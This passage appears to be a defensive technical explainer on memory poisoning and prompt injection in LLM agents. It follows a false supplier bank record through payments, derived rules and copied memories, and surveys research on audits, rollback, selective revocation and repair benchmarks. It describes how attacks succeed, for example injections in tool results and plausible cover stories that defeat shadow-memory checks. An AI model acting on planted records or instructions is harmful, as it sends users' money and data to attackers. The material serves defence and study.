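In another test, attackers repeatedly placed prompt injections in tool results over a long task. The attack success rate fell from at least 93% to zero with all three models, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points.

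The defence was weaker against an attacker who could read the shadow memory and the reasons for each rejection, and the attack then succeeded 25% of the time. In the paper's example, the attacker supplied a plausible story about events outside the current run, and the shadow memory contained nothing to contradict it.

A false record from an earlier session may cause the same difficulty, because the evidence about its origin is also outside the current run. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the threats they cover. Their results support checking actions against a protected history but don't show that shadow memory would stop the payment to the stranger.

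### Regular audits

A record that passes every check may still become outdated or conflict with new evidence. An auditor could compare all stored account numbers with signed contracts once a month, and review temporary procedures when they expire. If time is short, it makes sense to start with unconfirmed records that the agent often retrieves and that affect payments.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a poisoned record looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read. The auditor should therefore trace records across sessions.

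*MemGuard* (2026), a separate project from A-MemGuard, automates some of this upkeep. It stores each record with a score from a model that judged the original run, statistics on how the agent has used the record, and links to conflicting records. It uses this information to rank, merge or retire records. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents with this memory had a higher task completion rate than agents with the strongest alternative, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The tasks included programming and using websites. These results show that upkeep can improve an agent's work, but the tests didn't measure how well it removes planted records.

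### Tracing what a false record has affected

Suppose every check failed, and the company discovers on 30 April that the supplier never changed banks. The false record has already affected other records:

```
F  The paper supplier has a new bank account (false)
├── A  March run: paid £8,000 to that account
│   └── G  Rule: accept account changes sent by email
├── B  April run: paid £3,000 to that account
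└── C  Copy of F in the reconciliation agent's memory
```

The records of runs A and B also contain true information, namely that the supplier now sends each invoice as two files (A) and that the April order came in two deliveries (B). The agent has also stored 300 good records since the beginning of March, when the company last saved a snapshot of the agent's memory. The table compares three possible repairs.

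| Repair | What it leaves behind | Good data it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete F | A, B, G and C | None |
| Delete F and all its descendants | Nothing, if the company has found every link | The true details in A and B |
| Restore the invoice agent's memory from 1 March | C | The true details in A and B, and 300 other records |

Deleting F is quick, but the agent can still find the stranger's account number in its records of past payments. Rule G may do more damage than F did, because it would allow false account details for any supplier. Deleting G as well isn't enough, since the system may derive the same rule again from run A.

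Deleting every descendant solves this, provided the company can identify them all. If the reconciliation agent copied F without recording where it came from, C will remain, and the agent may confirm the stranger's account the next time someone asks.

The company can restore a snapshot of an agent's memory without tracing individual records in that memory, but it has to know when F arrived. A snapshot from 1 April would bring back F, A and G. The company has to restore or clean the other agent's memory separately.

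Ding and colleagues found that research on agents rarely covers rollback of any kind. They also warn that deleting a record may only remove it from search results while its content survives in other forms. Rollback is itself a security risk, since someone who can trigger it could restore an old false record or erase a correction.

### Keeping the good parts

A more careful repair would delete F, G and C, and rewrite A and B so that they keep the true details and mark the payments as mistakes. *selective revocation and replay post compromise recovery of explicit persisted state* proposes a similar method, which withdraws the compromised records and repeats the affected writes without them, so that good records can stay. Its strongest example, a travel case, needed four withdrawals and two repeated writes. The paper describes this as a narrow result about explicitly stored state.

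The invoice firm would need to withdraw all five items and repeat the writes for A and B. It shouldn't repeat the runs themselves, because that could send the payments again. Before feeding the old transcripts back into the write step, it would have to remove or correct the false account number in them, or the system would probably store it again.

It can be hard to tell which runs a false record affected. A retrieval log shows that F was in the agent's context, but not whether F changed what the agent did. In MemoryDojo's single-domain tests, agents acted on ordinary poisons in at most about a quarter of the cases where the system retrieved them. If the invoice agent had retrieved F in 40 runs and followed it in ten, deleting all 40 would throw away 30 sound ones. The company could first search the tool calls for the stranger's account number, then use counterfactual replay for the runs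 that are still unclear.

*MemPoison* offers some evidence that removing a false record helps right away. When the researchers took the poisoned item out of the retrieved memory, most of the affected answers returned to normal. This test changed what the model received for a single answer, so it doesn't show what happens when records derived from the false one are still in memory.

### How often agents repair their own memory

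In *MemSecBench*, published in July, Chen and colleagues measured repair directly. They wrote 310 cases from programming, office work and daily life, and ran them with OpenClaw and Hermes, using four memory systems and three models with each, for 24 combinations. In every case, an agent first met the false content during an ordinary task. If the content reached memory, the researchers made two copies of that memory, one to test whether the false record caused harm and the other to test whether the agent could repair the damage.

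The false content reached memory in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. In the repair test, the agent always received the same general request, which didn't identify the false record. A repair counted as complete only if it removed or neutralised the false content and preserved every good record on a list.

| Outcome of the repair | Share of poisoned cases (%) |
|---|---:|
| False content gone and all listed good records kept | 56.1 |
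| False content gone but at least one good record lost | 30.2 |
| All good records kept but false content still there | 6.4 |
| Both requirements failed | 7.3 |

A company that checked only whether the false content was gone would have counted 86.3% of the repairs as successful. The most common failure was deleting too much. The invoice agent, for example, might lose the supplier's real account number along with the false one.

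Complete repair rates ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 combinations. The table shows the percentages for GPT-5.5. "Native" is the memory that comes with each agent, and Mem0-Graph adds links between records to Mem0.

| Memory | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Native | 87.5 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7 | 35.0 |
| A-MEM | 93.3 | 24.0 |

A-MEM had the best result with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, even though the model was the same. A company therefore can't tell from the memory system alone how easy its agent will be to repair.

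A memory system could also be much easier to repair without being much more resistant to attack. When OpenClaw ran on DeepSeek, replacing its native memory with A-MEM lowered the attack success rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the complete repair rate from 46.3% to 87.6%.

The researchers ran each case once per combination, and a language model judged most of the outcomes. Its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time. An administrator who knows which record is false could probably do better than these agents, which received only a general request. But the test was easier than a real repair in one respect, because it started right after the false content entered memory, before any later run could build on it and create descendants like A, B and G.

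### Payments and messages already sent

Repairing the memory won't recover the £11,000 that the agent sent to a stranger. The company still has to pay the supplier, correct its accounts and ask the bank to recall the money. If the agent emailed confidential information to an outsider, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't undo the disclosure.

Ding and colleagues treat such commitments as separate from memory, and argue that each must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised it. That link lets the company start from F and list the payments to correct, rather than go through every payment since 3 March.

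Restoring memory can cause new mistakes. The snapshot from 1 March has no record of the payments the agent made in March and April, including the correct ones to other suppliers. If the agent relies on its memory to see which invoices are unpaid, it may pay some of them twice. The company should therefore stop the agent from making payments during the repair, and have it check the restored memory against the bank's records before payments resume.

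### Logs that must exist beforehand

Tracing and repair depend on information that a company usually can't reconstruct after an incident. The table shows what the invoice firm would need.

| Log | What it would show about the false record |
|---|---|
| Every write, with its text, source, time and session | Which email F came from, and when the agent stored it |
| Every retrieval, including records loaded automatically | Which runs had F in their context |
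| Links from each summary, rule or copy to its sources | That G came from run A, and C from F |
| Every tool call, with inputs, results and payment references | Which payments and messages to correct |
| Dated snapshots and old versions of changed records | What memory contained before 3 March |
| Full transcripts, with the model and instructions in use | Whether removing F changes the agent's decision |

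Each type of record helps with only part of the repair. A company with good snapshots but no write log can restore an earlier version of the memory, but has to guess which date is safe. If it logs writes but not retrievals, it can delete F but can't tell which runs to review.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit these logs, because an agent acting on a false record could also damage the evidence. The company should keep the logs for at least as long as the records they describe. If a summary can stay in memory for a year, a log that covers only the last 30 days may no longer show where the summary came from.

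Keeping everything also makes it harder to delete a customer's details on request, because the logs and snapshots will contain them too. If the company deletes the details from memory but later restores an old snapshot, they will come back. The company therefore needs a list of deletions to apply again after every restore, and the list should include false records it has already removed.
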